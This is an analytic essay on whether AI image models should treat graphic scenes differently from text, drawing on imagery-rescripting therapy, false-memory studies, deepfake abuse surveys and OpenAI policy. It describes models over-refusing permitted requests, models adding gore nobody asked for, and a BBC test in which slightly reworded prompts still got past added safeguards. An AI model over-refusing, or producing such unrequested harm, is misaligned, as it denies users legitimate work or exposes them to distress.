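The emotional force of images can also help people recover. In imagery rescripting, a patient imagines a distressing memory and then changes what happens in it. Therapists use it mainly for PTSD, but *Imagery Rescripting* (Arntz, 2025) also describes using it for nightmares, grief and feared future events. If a picture on a screen could help in a similar way, a model that refused to draw distressing scenes would protect some users from being upset, but it would also withhold pictures that could help others.

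### From the worst moment to a different ending

One of Arntz's examples is about a woman who, as a girl, needed comfort from her mother after severe bullying at school. Her mother threatened to lock her up if she didn't stop asking for attention.

Under Arntz's protocol, the woman first describes the event in a few sentences and says which moment still troubles her most. Suppose it is the threat. She then closes her eyes and imagines the scene from the beginning, through the girl's eyes and in the present tense. The therapist keeps asking what she sees, hears and smells, what she feels and where in her body, and what she is thinking.

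When the patient reaches the threat, the therapist also asks what she needs, and from here the scene departs from what happened. The therapist enters the scene, saying "I am now standing between you and your mother", and angrily tells the mother that her daughter needs help, not threats. The therapist then asks the patient how her mother responds. If the mother takes no notice, the therapist tries something else, and the two of them can rewind the scene as often as they like.

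Once the threat is over, the therapist tells the girl that she did nothing wrong and that her mother must have some emotional problem to react like this. The rest of the scene, often the longest part, meets the girl's other needs. Someone may hug her or take her to stay with a happier family. The scene ends with something pleasant, such as pancakes or a favourite film.

The full treatment has 12 sessions. In the last six, the patient imagines entering the scene as an adult and rescuing the child, then imagines the scene again as the child. Patients used to do this from the start, but Arntz found that many with severe problems felt as helpless as they had as children, and that others blamed the child.

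Arntz starts the new ending at the worst moment because a laboratory study found that this worked much better than starting earlier. The comforting part therefore seems to depend on the distressing image just before it. But the patient doesn't have to relive everything, because the therapist tells her to skip ahead if the worst moment takes too long to arrive.

### Why an invented ending might help

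The woman knows that no therapist ever confronted her mother, so it isn't obvious why imagining it should make her feel better years later.

One explanation is that the new ending changes the memory itself. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it temporarily modifiable before the brain stores it again. What the woman imagines during that time could become part of the memory.

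*Imagine yourself as a little girl…* (Bączek, Karkosz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 180 young adults who had a strong fear of failure and remembered a parent criticizing them. One group imagined the criticism as it had happened, and another rescripted it. A third group recalled it, waited ten minutes and then rescripted it, because the theory suggests that memories are easiest to change about ten minutes after recall. Each group repeated its exercise four times in two weeks, guided by recordings.

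Sadness at the worst moment fell by roughly 40% in all three groups, although Bączek and colleagues had expected the delayed version to work best. On a few measures, such as how agitated people felt at that moment, the delayed version did slightly worse than ordinary rescripting. The trial therefore does not support the idea that rescripting works by changing the stored memory.

The trial isn't strong evidence for rescripting either, since imagining the criticism unchanged worked about as well. It had no untreated group, and people also became less upset by a second memory of criticism that they had not worked on, so some of the improvement may have come from time passing or from rating the same memories repeatedly. After six months, some skin responses had partly returned in the group that only relived the criticism. This hints in favour of rescripting, but it was one positive result among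 dozens of comparisons.

Another explanation is that the original memory stays unchanged and the new scene becomes a second memory that competes with it. An angry voice could then remind the woman of either the threat or the rescue, and therapy makes the rescue more likely to come to mind. If so, her old fear could return in situations where she recalls the threat instead.

Rescripting may instead leave the remembered facts the same and change what they mean to the patient. The woman still remembers the threat, but no longer takes it as proof that she was a bad child. *When the present visits the past* describes a similar approach to PTSD, in which therapists help patients update their memory of the worst moment with thoughts such as "I did not die" or "It was not my fault". Arntz favours this explanation and cites studies that tracked patients' beliefs during treatment. In a pilot study,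 patients also improved more when the new scene met their needs better.

These explanations overlap, because a new meaning could either replace the old one or compete with it. Arntz considers it an open question which of these happens. The answer matters for relapse and for anyone who may have to testify, since a witness's memory of the facts needs to stay the same.

### Trials against EMDR and other treatments

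Rescripting did as well as EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing) in a trial with 155 adults who had PTSD from trauma before the age of 16. In EMDR, the patient recalls the trauma while making eye movements or feeling alternating taps. Boterhoven de Haan, Lee and colleagues (2020) offered patients up to 12 sessions of one treatment or the other, usually over six weeks (*Imagery rescripting and eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing as treatment for adults*).

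Eight weeks after treatment, PTSD symptoms had fallen very substantially in both groups (d = 1.72 for rescripting and 1.73 for EMDR). Interviewers rated the symptoms without knowing which treatment each patient had received. At the one-year assessment, 81% of patients no longer met the criteria for PTSD. Only 7.7% had dropped out, although some clinicians had worried that people with childhood trauma could not tolerate this kind of therapy.

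These effect sizes compare patients with themselves before treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. Any such recovery was probably small, because 92 of the patients first spent an average of seven weeks on a waiting list and did not improve. The treatments also carried some risk. Two patients entered psychiatric hospital with worse PTSD symptoms and suicidal thoughts. Both attributed this partly to the study, though one had also just been in a road accident.

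Comparisons with untreated patients give a lower figure. Kip, Schoppe and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of imagery rescripting in treating mental disorders associated with aversive memories*, pooled 17 randomised trials with 908 patients who had PTSD, anxiety disorders, depression or eating disorders. In seven trials, rescripting did better than a waiting list or a similar control (g = 0.68), but the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find no benefit. In 11 trials that compared rescripting with EMDR, exposure or cognitive therapy, there was almost no difference (g = −0.01).

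Rescripting may have advantages that a PTSD score misses. *Treating PTSD with Imagery Rescripting in underweight eating disorder patients* describes an early trial that compared reliving a trauma in imagination with a combination of reliving and rescripting. Both reduced PTSD symptoms by similar amounts, but the combination did more for anger, shame and guilt, and fewer patients dropped out. (Arntz helped develop the protocol and is also an author of the EMDR trial and the meta-analysis, so trials by unconnected groups would be especially useful.)

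EMDR patients improved as much as those who had imagery rescripting, even though they didn't imagine a new ending. This weakens the case that picturing a rescue is what heals people. In both treatments, much of the improvement may come from facing the memory for a limited time with a therapist present.

Results from healthy volunteers are mixed too. In a 2012 experiment, Muriel Hagenaars and Arntz found that people who rescripted an upsetting film soon after seeing it developed fewer intrusive memories than people who did other imagery tasks. But in *Does treating emotional memories come at a price?*, Aleksic, Ehring and colleagues tested single sessions of rescripting, EMDR and reliving in imagination, and none significantly reduced the number of intrusive memories. EMDR and reliving did lower a combined score for how frequent and distressing the memories were.

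### Whether a generated picture could do the same

In rescripting, the therapist talks and the patient imagines, normally without a picture on a screen, so the trials are evidence about mental images guided by words. A model that only writes could lead someone through the same steps. In a related treatment for nightmares, patients write down the dream, write a different ending and imagine that ending repeatedly. Arntz also cites a randomised trial in which written self-help instructions for rescripting worked, although the effects tended to be smaller than with a therapist.

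If a model refuses to draw a scene but will still write about it, the user may therefore lose less than it first appears. *Effects of Imagery Rescripting Versus Rumination on Emotion Regulation* says that in some laboratory studies rescripting changed people's emotions more than verbal processing did. But those studies compared two ways of thinking, so they don't show that a picture on a screen would add anything.

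Pictures might be most useful to people who cannot form mental images. Arntz suggests having these patients act out the new scene with an empty chair or other people, or imagine only its sounds. A series of generated pictures could be another option. Patients already bring childhood photographs to sessions to help them recall a memory.

Image generation complicates rescripting because the model does the imagining that the patient normally does. The woman can already picture her mother's face, but a model has to invent one or copy it from a photograph. In her imagination she can approach the threat slowly, while a generated picture shows it all at once. If the rescue looks wrong, she can ask for another version, just as she could rewind an imagined scene, but she has to look at each failed attempt first.

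She would also be alone if the scene went badly. Arntz warns that attackers in patients' imaginations sometimes fight back, and that an unprepared therapist who loses the fight can strengthen the original memory. Therapists learn to keep trying, for example by calling in imaginary police or shrinking the attacker. Someone using an image model at home may stop at a picture in which the attacker is winning.

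The closest test of generated media in this role is a pilot study of deepfakes, AI-made videos of real people doing or saying things they did not. In *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen et al., 2022), two women with PTSD after sexual violence spoke by video call to a deepfake of the perpetrator, while a therapist supplied the answers. Both women knew the video was fake but found it convincing, and afterwards both reported fewer PTSD symptoms and less self-blame.

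The study had two patients and no comparison group, so it can't show that the video caused the improvement. It does show that a patient can want a picture that many people would consider cruel to generate. But a therapist decided what the likeness said, and an ordinary image model doesn't provide that oversight.

### Pictures that express distress

People may also want a picture because they struggle to tell someone else how they feel. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, He and Qian (2025) asked 20 Chinese students at British universities to describe times they had been distressed. One compared life in the UK to being "a little goldfish in a small tank". Another compared sharing hurts with friends to rabbits huddling together for warmth.

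He and Qian chose five descriptions from each student, 100 in total. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, expanded each description in four ways and drew a picture from each version, making 400 pictures. One version came from a basic prompt, and the other three came from prompts to act as an illustrator, a photographer or a creative artist. The students then rated how much each picture would help them express their feelings to others.

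| Prompt | Average helpfulness (0–6) |
|---|---|
| Illustrator | 2.84 |
| Basic | 2.52 |
| Creative artist | 2.18 |
| Photographer | 2.10 |

The overall average was 2.4, a little above the score for "slightly helpful". He and Qian take this as a positive result, but nobody rated how well the written descriptions worked on their own, so the study doesn't show how much the pictures added. The ratings also measured how helpful the pictures would be for communicating, not whether the students felt better.

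The students' ratings had almost no relation to a computer measure of how well each picture matched its text. In their comments, the students mostly valued pictures that captured their emotional state or sense of themselves. That is hard for a model to judge, which may explain why their average rating was low even though they had supplied the descriptions.

He and Qian note that the model's safety filtering may have affected the pictures. They don't say how often, but such filtering could plausibly do harm. Pictures of goldfish and rabbits are unlikely to upset anyone, yet a filter triggered by words such as "hopeless" could block the request or lead to something blandly cheerful. A filter based on what the picture would show is less likely to make this mistake than one based on signs of distress in the request.

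There is still little other research on generated pictures in mental health care. He and Qian summarise one study in which participants said the pictures helped them put emotions into words, and another that found therapists were growing more optimistic about using them in art therapy. They also cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of uses of generative AI in health care involved making images, compared with 73% for text. These studies suggest that some people like the pictures, but they don't show that the pictures work as a treatment.

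### Pictures that change what people remember

A picture of a past event may also alter a person's memory of it. According to *Memory distortion for traumatic events* (Strange and Takarangi, 2015), people don't store each detail with a record of its source. Something they have imagined vividly or seen on the news can later feel as familiar as something that happened to them.

Over time, people tend to remember more trauma than they experienced. In one study that Strange and Takarangi describe, researchers asked veterans of the 1991 Gulf War whether they had experienced events such as sniper fire, one month after their return and again two years later. Of these veterans, 88% changed at least one answer, mostly from "no" to "yes". Those with worse symptoms of re-experiencing the war were more likely to add events. Some may have been more willing to talk the second time, so a new "yes" was not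 necessarily a false memory.

An experiment can rule that out, because the researchers know exactly what people saw. Strange and Takarangi showed volunteers a film of a fatal car crash with some scenes cut out. The next day, they claimed to have seen 26% of the missing scenes. The volunteers made this mistake more often with the most traumatic scenes, such as a child screaming for her parents, than with minor ones, such as a rescue helicopter arriving.

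In a follow-up experiment, volunteers who saw a short written description in place of each missing scene falsely remembered more than those who saw only static. A written account of a crash can therefore distort memory too, probably because readers picture what it describes. Telling volunteers beforehand that scenes were missing reduced false memories.

Generated pictures can change memories more directly. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and others showed 200 people a set of photographs, then later showed them either the same set or versions that AI had edited or animated. The edited photographs led to more false memories. Videos made from edited photographs had the strongest effect, leading to about twice as many false memories as the unedited photographs. The participants had seen the originals only briefly, so a memory from their own lives might be harder to change.

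Rescripting also adds invented scenes to real memories, so it could carry the same danger. *Effects of Imagery-Based Interventions on Voluntary Memory*, a review of 95 studies, says that trauma survivors are often told to delay treatment in case it damages their credibility in court, even though waiting can slow their recovery. The evidence on rescripting is reassuring so far. In the laboratory comparison with EMDR and reliving, none of the treatments made memories less accurate. Kip and colleagues cite a study in which people who had rescripted remembered the facts better than people who had done a control task.

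Part of the reason may be that therapists take precautions. Arntz tells them to make clear that the new scene is fantasy, which makes it easier for patients to remember later that they invented it. That advice draws on an online film experiment, Aleksic, Reineck and colleagues' *When does imagery rescripting become a double-edged sword?* (2024). Therapists should also avoid suggesting details of the original event that the patient hasn't reported.

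An image model can't follow that last piece of advice. To draw the girl and her mother, it has to choose the mother's expression, how close she is standing and whether her hand is raised, and the woman may later mistake those details for her own memories. A picture of the new ending contains just as many invented details, but a therapist standing in a childhood home is much harder to mistake for a memory. It is therefore safer for the woman to recall the threat herself and have the model draw only what comes after.

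## What changes when a model makes the picture

Almost all the pictures in the experiments so far were photographs. Premise 4, that pictures made by models affect people in the same way, therefore needs its own evidence.

### Generated scenes and ordinary photographs

For *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose pleasant, neutral and unpleasant research photographs, including scenes of injury and mutilation, and had an image model generate a counterpart to each from a written description. In two rounds with different pictures, 109 participants saw the photographs and their counterparts in random order, without being told where any of them came from.

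When people rated a photograph as very unpleasant, they usually gave its generated counterpart a similar rating (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Gilbert and colleagues also measured the late positive potential, an electrical brain response that grows with how much a picture engages the viewer emotionally. Emotional pictures produced a larger response than neutral ones in both sets, but the effect was smaller for generated pictures (0.63, compared with 0.79 for photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the second round). The effect on pupils, which widen with arousal, was also smaller for generated pictures.

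This doesn't necessarily mean that a generated injury is less upsetting than a photographed one. The effect is the difference between responses to emotional and neutral pictures. Neutral generated pictures produced a larger brain response than neutral photographs, which narrows that difference. The brain and pupil analyses also combined pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and a written description may leave out what made the original photograph so hard to look at.

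Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, generated scenes much like the crash example, including a car hitting a person on the road. In two studies, people rated 160 and 200 pictures. The more negative they found a picture, the more arousing it tended to be, as with standard research photographs. Chiu and colleagues kept some obviously AI-made pictures because they wanted to arouse emotion, not to fool anyone. But they didn't show matching photographs, so real crash scenes might have aroused more emotion.

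The closest evidence for video concerns faces. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (Becker, Conduit and colleagues, 2024) found that people perceived emotions similarly in deepfakes and in real videos, but that emotions looked less intense in cruder animations made by blending photographs. Participants were judging the emotion on the face, though, and a viewer can see that a face is frightened without feeling afraid.

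### Knowing that a picture is artificial

A user who asks a model for a crash scene knows the result is invented, whereas Gilbert and colleagues did not tell their participants where the pictures came from. If knowing a picture is invented dampens emotion, it protects the person who requests the picture more than someone who later sees it in a feed.

In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of believing that a face is AI-generated, using only photographs of real people. They told 30 participants that they would see a mixture of real and AI-generated faces, and showed the word "REAL" or "FAKE" before each one. Participants rated how negative or positive each expression was, from 1 to 101.

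People rated smiles 75.0 on average with the "REAL" label and 73.1 with the "FAKE" label. Compared with neutral faces, the "FAKE" label made smiles about 5% less positive. The label made no reliable difference to ratings of angry faces, which were slightly more negative, if anything, with the "FAKE" label.

The brain recordings were broadly consistent with the ratings. Smiles that people believed were real produced different early responses than neutral faces did, while supposedly fake smiles did not. Angry faces produced the usual responses whether they were labeled real or fake. But when Eiserbeck and colleagues directly compared the effect of a smile under the two labels, the difference in brain responses was not statistically reliable.

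They suggest that people react quickly to an angry face because it may signal danger, regardless of what they know about it. If so, we can't assume the result extends to a crash scene, because an injured stranger does not threaten the viewer. Someone who knows that the woman beside the road never existed may feel less pity for her but just as much disgust at her injuries. That is a guess, and testing it would require putting the same labels on pictures of accidents.

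In a more recent experiment, labels did not change the emotional response. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and generated faces. Some faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely, and others had no label. The late positive potential, an EEG measure of emotional response, was about the same whatever the face's true source or label.

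The participants noticed the labels. They looked at labelled faces more often but more briefly, and a false label produced a brain response associated with reconsidering what one has seen. But the generated faces came from simple prompts such as "photo of a woman", so they may have aroused little emotion for a label to reduce.

Labels seem to matter more for art. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, people who thought a human had made a work reported more emotional arousal (average 4.09) than people who thought an AI had made it (average 3.17; d = 0.35). *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes similar results for paintings, video art and music, and offers the possible explanation that people value art partly for conveying what the artist felt. A picture of a crash can be upsetting without conveying an artist's feelings.

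Believing that an AI made a picture can also go with more negative feelings rather than weaker ones. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, the more strongly people believed that an artwork was AI-generated, the less they liked it and the more negative their emotions were. Some may have decided that an AI made a picture because they already disliked it.

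None of these experiments used graphic scenes. The evidence from faces gives little reason to think that knowing a picture is artificial makes it much less upsetting. Eiserbeck and colleagues warn that flagging a negative picture as fake may not protect people from it. The two women who confronted a deepfake of their attacker in therapy also knew it was fake but found it convincing.

### How realistic the pictures are

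Someone who finds an unlabelled picture in a feed can judge it only by its appearance, which is often not enough to tell whether a face is real. Mitrevska and colleagues cite a large study in which people did no better than chance at telling generated faces from photographs, and training them to spot flaws helped very little. In another study they cite, people judged some generated faces to be human more often than they did real ones, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

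Violent scenes are harder to draw convincingly than portraits. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people rate 1,500 pictures from five models that anyone can download. Requests for gore produced harmful pictures 89.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for sexually explicit requests. The rate for self-harm was 34.5%, and most of those pictures showed graphic violence. Asking for harmful content did not make the pictures much less plausible or photorealistic.

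One of the more capable models, FLUX.1-dev, produced pictures that were both harmful and clearly realistic in 30.9% of cases. The other pictures were harmless, not clearly realistic, or both. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones are probably more capable. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the models' external safety filters, so these rates measure what the models can draw, not what users of a filtered service are likely to see.

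The raters judged whether pictures were harmful and realistic, not how upset they felt. More realism probably makes a crash scene more upsetting, but none of these studies varied realism while keeping the scene the same. Gilbert and colleagues suggest measuring how real each picture looks to viewers, which might explain why generated pictures had weaker effects in their study.

An unrealistic picture can be upsetting too. Chiu and colleagues often got pictures with distorted faces and limbs, and had to redraw parts of them. A badly drawn arm that looks like a mistake in a picture of a birthday party could look like an injury in a crash scene.

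### Details nobody asked for

Unwanted details are likely to be most upsetting when the request was harmless. Someone who asks for a picture of an empty street and gets one with a body on the pavement has had no chance to prepare. If they had asked for a picture of a crash, they would usually have imagined it already, at least vaguely, although the model's version might be worse or milder than what they imagined.

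Some image models may tend to produce frightening pictures. In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain (2024) compared the emotions that prompts and the resulting pictures were likely to evoke. Pictures from Stable Diffusion models tended to evoke fear whatever the prompt, and over-represented it compared with five other emotions. Mehta and Buntain suspect that the models were trained on too many frightening pictures.

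These emotion estimates came from software rather than from asking viewers. The software may have labeled images as fearful because of odd lighting or badly drawn faces that most people would barely notice. The models are also a few years old, so the bias may not exist in current ones.

In *Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions*, Azuaje, Liew and colleagues (2023) used a program that turned each sentence of a user's story into a picture to try to distract people from a bad mood, and asked users how they felt. In the main experiment, 388 people first recalled either an anxious, sad or stressful time or an ordinary routine. They then spent at least three minutes writing the opening of a short story, about half of them with pictures and half without.

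The pictures had no reliable effect overall, although Azuaje and colleagues saw some signs of benefit in people who started out in a bad mood. Comments from another 54 users suggested that the pictures could undermine the benefit of writing. According to Chiu and colleagues, some users found them negative and unsettling, though nobody had asked for such pictures and the researchers had intended the opposite. But the program used an early kind of image model, and today's models would make fewer mistakes.

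Current systems can also produce gruesome pictures when the request mentions nothing gruesome. According to CybersecAsia, the BBC reported that ChatGPT's image generator had drawn severe injuries and dead bodies, sometimes combined with sexual content, for prompts that did not explicitly ask for violence or sex. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but people familiar with the tests said that slightly changed prompts still produced such pictures.

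The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the episode shows that such pictures are possible, not that ordinary users often see them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues cite research on "harm amplification", in which a model adds harmful content to a picture even though the prompt looked safe. That is closer to an ordinary user's experience, but developers need to know how often it happens.

A model can add a body to a story as well as to a picture, and none of this research compares the two. But an image model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, while a text model can leave more of it unspecified.

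### Pictures of the user's own life

A user can upload a photograph of their sister and ask the model to show her in a crash. An ordinary drawing of a crash shows a stranger, so the user would have to imagine their sister in it to give it the same personal meaning. The participants in Gilbert and colleagues' study saw no personalized pictures, so its results may underestimate how upsetting the most personal pictures can be.

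Even harmless pictures of this kind can bother people who didn't ask for them. *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* (Foley, 2026) reports complaints from users whose photographs had been generated or edited without their consent. The objection is to losing control over how one appears, which even a flattering edit can cause.

Researchers disagree about whether people should turn their own traumas into pictures. *AI-empowered imagery writing* proposes doing so as part of a writing exercise for mental health. The program would match the colours and brightness of each picture to the writer's emotions. This might help people who struggle to express their feelings and would otherwise write down only the facts.

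Azuaje and colleagues considered writing about real traumas too risky for people working alone online, even before a model turned the writing into pictures, so they asked for fiction instead. Someone who writes about a crash can stay with the facts until they feel ready to go further, but a model might immediately draw the part they were avoiding.

Generated pictures could also change how people remember a trauma, as edited photographs can. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) raises this possibility for survivors of childhood abuse whose likenesses appear in new synthetic material. They may have to deal with invented scenes as well as real memories. It isn't yet clear whether this leads to a distinct pattern of trauma.

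Pictures of the dead raise similar problems. A man may find comfort in a picture of his late father at his wedding, while his sister may be distressed to receive it without warning. A picture of how the father died would be riskier, especially if the son was not there. He may have imagined the death many times, but the picture gives him one particular version to remember. People can develop intrusive images of accidents they have only heard described, so the son could develop them even if he did not see the death.

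The son and his sister might also disagree about whether the picture should exist, and their father can't settle the matter. The answer depends partly on how upsetting the picture is and partly on what he would have wanted.

### The person in the picture

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using its built-in AI tool, Grok, to make large numbers of sexualised pictures. Elon Musk, who owns X, had just announced a feature that let users edit any posted picture with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million such pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

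The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million Grok had made. With the help of an AI tool, they classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on this figure. The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on 101 pictures. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

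The definition matters more than the sampling. It included photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, and of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many of the people had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised. The findings therefore don't show that Grok undressed 3 million people without their consent. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added restrictions on undressing people on January 14.

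Surveys give a better idea of how many people this kind of abuse affects. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne. About 7% said that, since turning 18, someone had used AI to make or alter intimate pictures of them without consent, shared such pictures, or threatened to. Almost 87% of these people said it had affected their lives in at least one way, such as their health, relationships, work or finances. (According to RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Google's trust and safety researchers are partners in the wider project.)

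Men reported this abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2% versus 3.8%), but women reported more negative reactions, including fear for their safety. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in 10 countries about all non-consensual intimate pictures, not just AI-made ones. Women and men had experienced such abuse at similar rates, but women also reported greater harm in this survey. Counting victims or pictures is therefore a poor way to measure the damage.

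A picture can harm the person it shows even if it doesn't upset the people who look at it. A stranger will rarely be distressed by a picture of a woman in a bikini, but the woman may be humiliated if she never posed for it and her colleagues see it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports that some people who make such pictures find them funny. Their amusement doesn't reduce the harm to her and may well increase it.

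Knowing a picture is fake doesn't remove the harm. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, victims report humiliation, violation, anxiety and a loss of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic. A threat to release a picture can also frighten someone before anyone else has seen it.

The picture is harmful because someone used a person's likeness without permission and exposed that person to others. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people in the same three countries to judge invented cases. Respondents' judgements varied with who the target was and how someone had used the picture. Both factors are separate from how strongly the picture affects the viewer.

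The depicted person may also see the picture, and their reaction matters a great deal. Delaney (2026), in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*, writes about Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist who campaigned against rape content in video games. People angry about the campaign sent her AI-generated pictures of herself being tortured and murdered, along with written death and rape threats, and someone published her home address.

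A stranger might find those pictures as upsetting as any other scene of murder. For Roper, they were also threats, like the written messages, from people who might know where she lived. We can't tell from her account whether the pictures or the messages did more harm, and showing the same pictures to volunteers in an experiment wouldn't reproduce most of what made them frightening to her.

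## Whether pictures and text should follow different rules

Even if pictures upset people somewhat more than text does, they may not need a separate rule. Premise 5 depends on what a separate rule would add and what drawbacks it would have. OpenAI and Google, at least, have so far put gore in both media under a single rule.

### What the companies do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, models should not produce erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, or "extreme gore", except in contexts such as science, history, news and art. The same rule applies to text, audio and visual content. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app also treat describing and depicting gore together.

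OpenAI can vary this rule for a particular product or age group, but users and outside developers cannot override it. Someone who builds a horror game on an OpenAI model has to rely on the exception for art. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the rule. The company then reorganised the Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

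Brown (2024), writing for the magazine Reason, reports that OpenAI's first draft of the rule barred material that "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting". Its examples included extreme gore but also unsolicited profanity, which annoys some people but rarely upsets anyone for long. This standard has more to do with offence than with distress, and it gives little reason to treat pictures and text differently.

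Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, thought pictures were different. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in March 2025 when ChatGPT gained a new image generator, Jang called images "visceral" and felt that setting policy for them carried more weight than it had for other launches. Yet Jang was defending looser rules, as OpenAI moved from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang also argued that companies tend to overlook the good uses that refusals prevent.

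Jang credits images with "unmatched delight and shock" but cites no experiments on how strongly pictures affect people. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't establish how strict the rules for pictures should be. If pictures have more power to please as well as to upset, refusing to make one also deprives people of more enjoyment.

OpenAI once planned to set different rules for the two media. A complaint on its user forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, refers to chief executive Sam Altman's promise in October 2025 to allow erotica for adults. The planned "adult mode" would have allowed erotic text but no erotic pictures. OpenAI shelved it in March 2026, and the reported reasons were not mainly about emotional intensity.

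A company can have good reasons, unrelated to upsetting the user, for treating pictures and text differently. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. An erotic picture can expose a recognisable person in a way that a story about an invented couple cannot.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers depend on the user's age and apply to both pictures and text. Under *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), models should take extra care with graphic content and self-harm when the user is 13 to 17. According to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the under-18 version of ChatGPT also reduces violent roleplay, which people mostly do in text. If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the under-18 settings and lets adults prove their age.

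### Extra checks on pictures

The checks on pictures are more distinctive than the rule itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks. A language model first checks the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction may combine into a malicious edit. The second model also checks the generated picture before the user sees it.

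The last check can catch details that nobody asked for, which no check on the request could do. A final check is also easy to add, because the picture is complete before anyone looks at it, while chatbots usually display text as they write it. (The checks are not perfect. In a test designed to provoke violations, about 1% of prompts still led to an unsafe picture that the system would have shown.)

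These checks don't show that OpenAI considers pictures more upsetting. The new risk it names for this model is that greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. Its invisible watermarks help people trace where a picture came from but don't make the picture less distressing.

The system also screens pictures for dangerous biological information, because an image model can draw a page of text. To test what the model knew, OpenAI had it write out its reasoning and answer inside an image. Anyone writing a rule only for pictures would have to decide whether an image of text counts as a picture.

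### The case for a single rule

What a model depicts may matter more than the medium. In Redmond's experiment, graphic audio without pictures upset participants at least as much as video of news anchors who left out the injuries. Usée and colleagues found almost no difference in ratings between photographs and well-written passages about the same scenes.

A single rule for pictures and text is easier to explain and harder to get around. If a model refuses to draw a crash but describes every injury, the user can paste the description into another company's image generator. With separate rules, a developer would also have to decide which one applied to comics, illustrated stories and narrated videos, which combine pictures and words.

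The main difficulty is that the same rule can affect text and pictures differently. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or correct sensitive material that the user has supplied, as long as they add nothing to it. A model can therefore correct the grammar in someone's account of a stabbing, but to illustrate the account it would have to choose a face, a room and the position of the knife. This exception helps people who want text much more than people who want pictures, although OpenAI did not write it as a rule about media.

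Even a developer with a single rule for both media would need to explain "extreme" separately for text and pictures, with examples for each. A sentence can state that a man lost his leg without describing the wound, but a picture of him at that moment has to show the wound or hide it.

### The case for stricter rules on pictures

A viewer may take in most of a picture before deciding to look away. Pictures also reach people who couldn't read the same content as text. Jang notes that images cross language barriers, and for the same reason a four-year-old who finds a parent's phone can understand a drawing of a dead woman but not a written description of her. Human reviewers also have to look at the worst pictures.

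A stricter rule for pictures also takes less away from users than a complete ban, because they can still have the scene in words. But it prevents less distress too, because a description can also upset people. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 people ask for a graphic scene, and that a picture would badly upset 60 of them and a description would badly upset 40. If the model provides only the description, 20 fewer people are badly upset, rather than 60 fewer, and the model refuses a picture to 940 people who wanted one and would have been fine.

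Whether that is worth doing depends on how badly the 20 would have suffered. The rule looks excessive if they would have felt shaken for ten minutes, but reasonable if several of them would have had intrusive memories for months. We can't tell from the experiments which is closer to the truth, because they exclude the people most at risk and seldom follow participants for more than a week.

The 940 refusals are over-refusals, meaning the model declined requests that the policy should have allowed. Requests involving history, news and art are especially likely to be refused this way because automatic checks often flag their subjects as violations. Jang makes a similar point about swastikas, which have caused great pain but also belong in a lesson on Nazi Germany. OpenAI chose to work on identifying harmful uses instead of banning the symbol. The forum complaint about the mismatch between the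 policy and the model's behavior suggests that a written exception for art isn't enough if the model doesn't apply it, though one user's complaint can't show how often that happens.

The argument for strict rules is strongest for video and interactive scenes, given the results from virtual reality. A developer could reasonably set stricter limits on them than on still pictures, for which the evidence is weaker.

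### The case for rules based on likely effect

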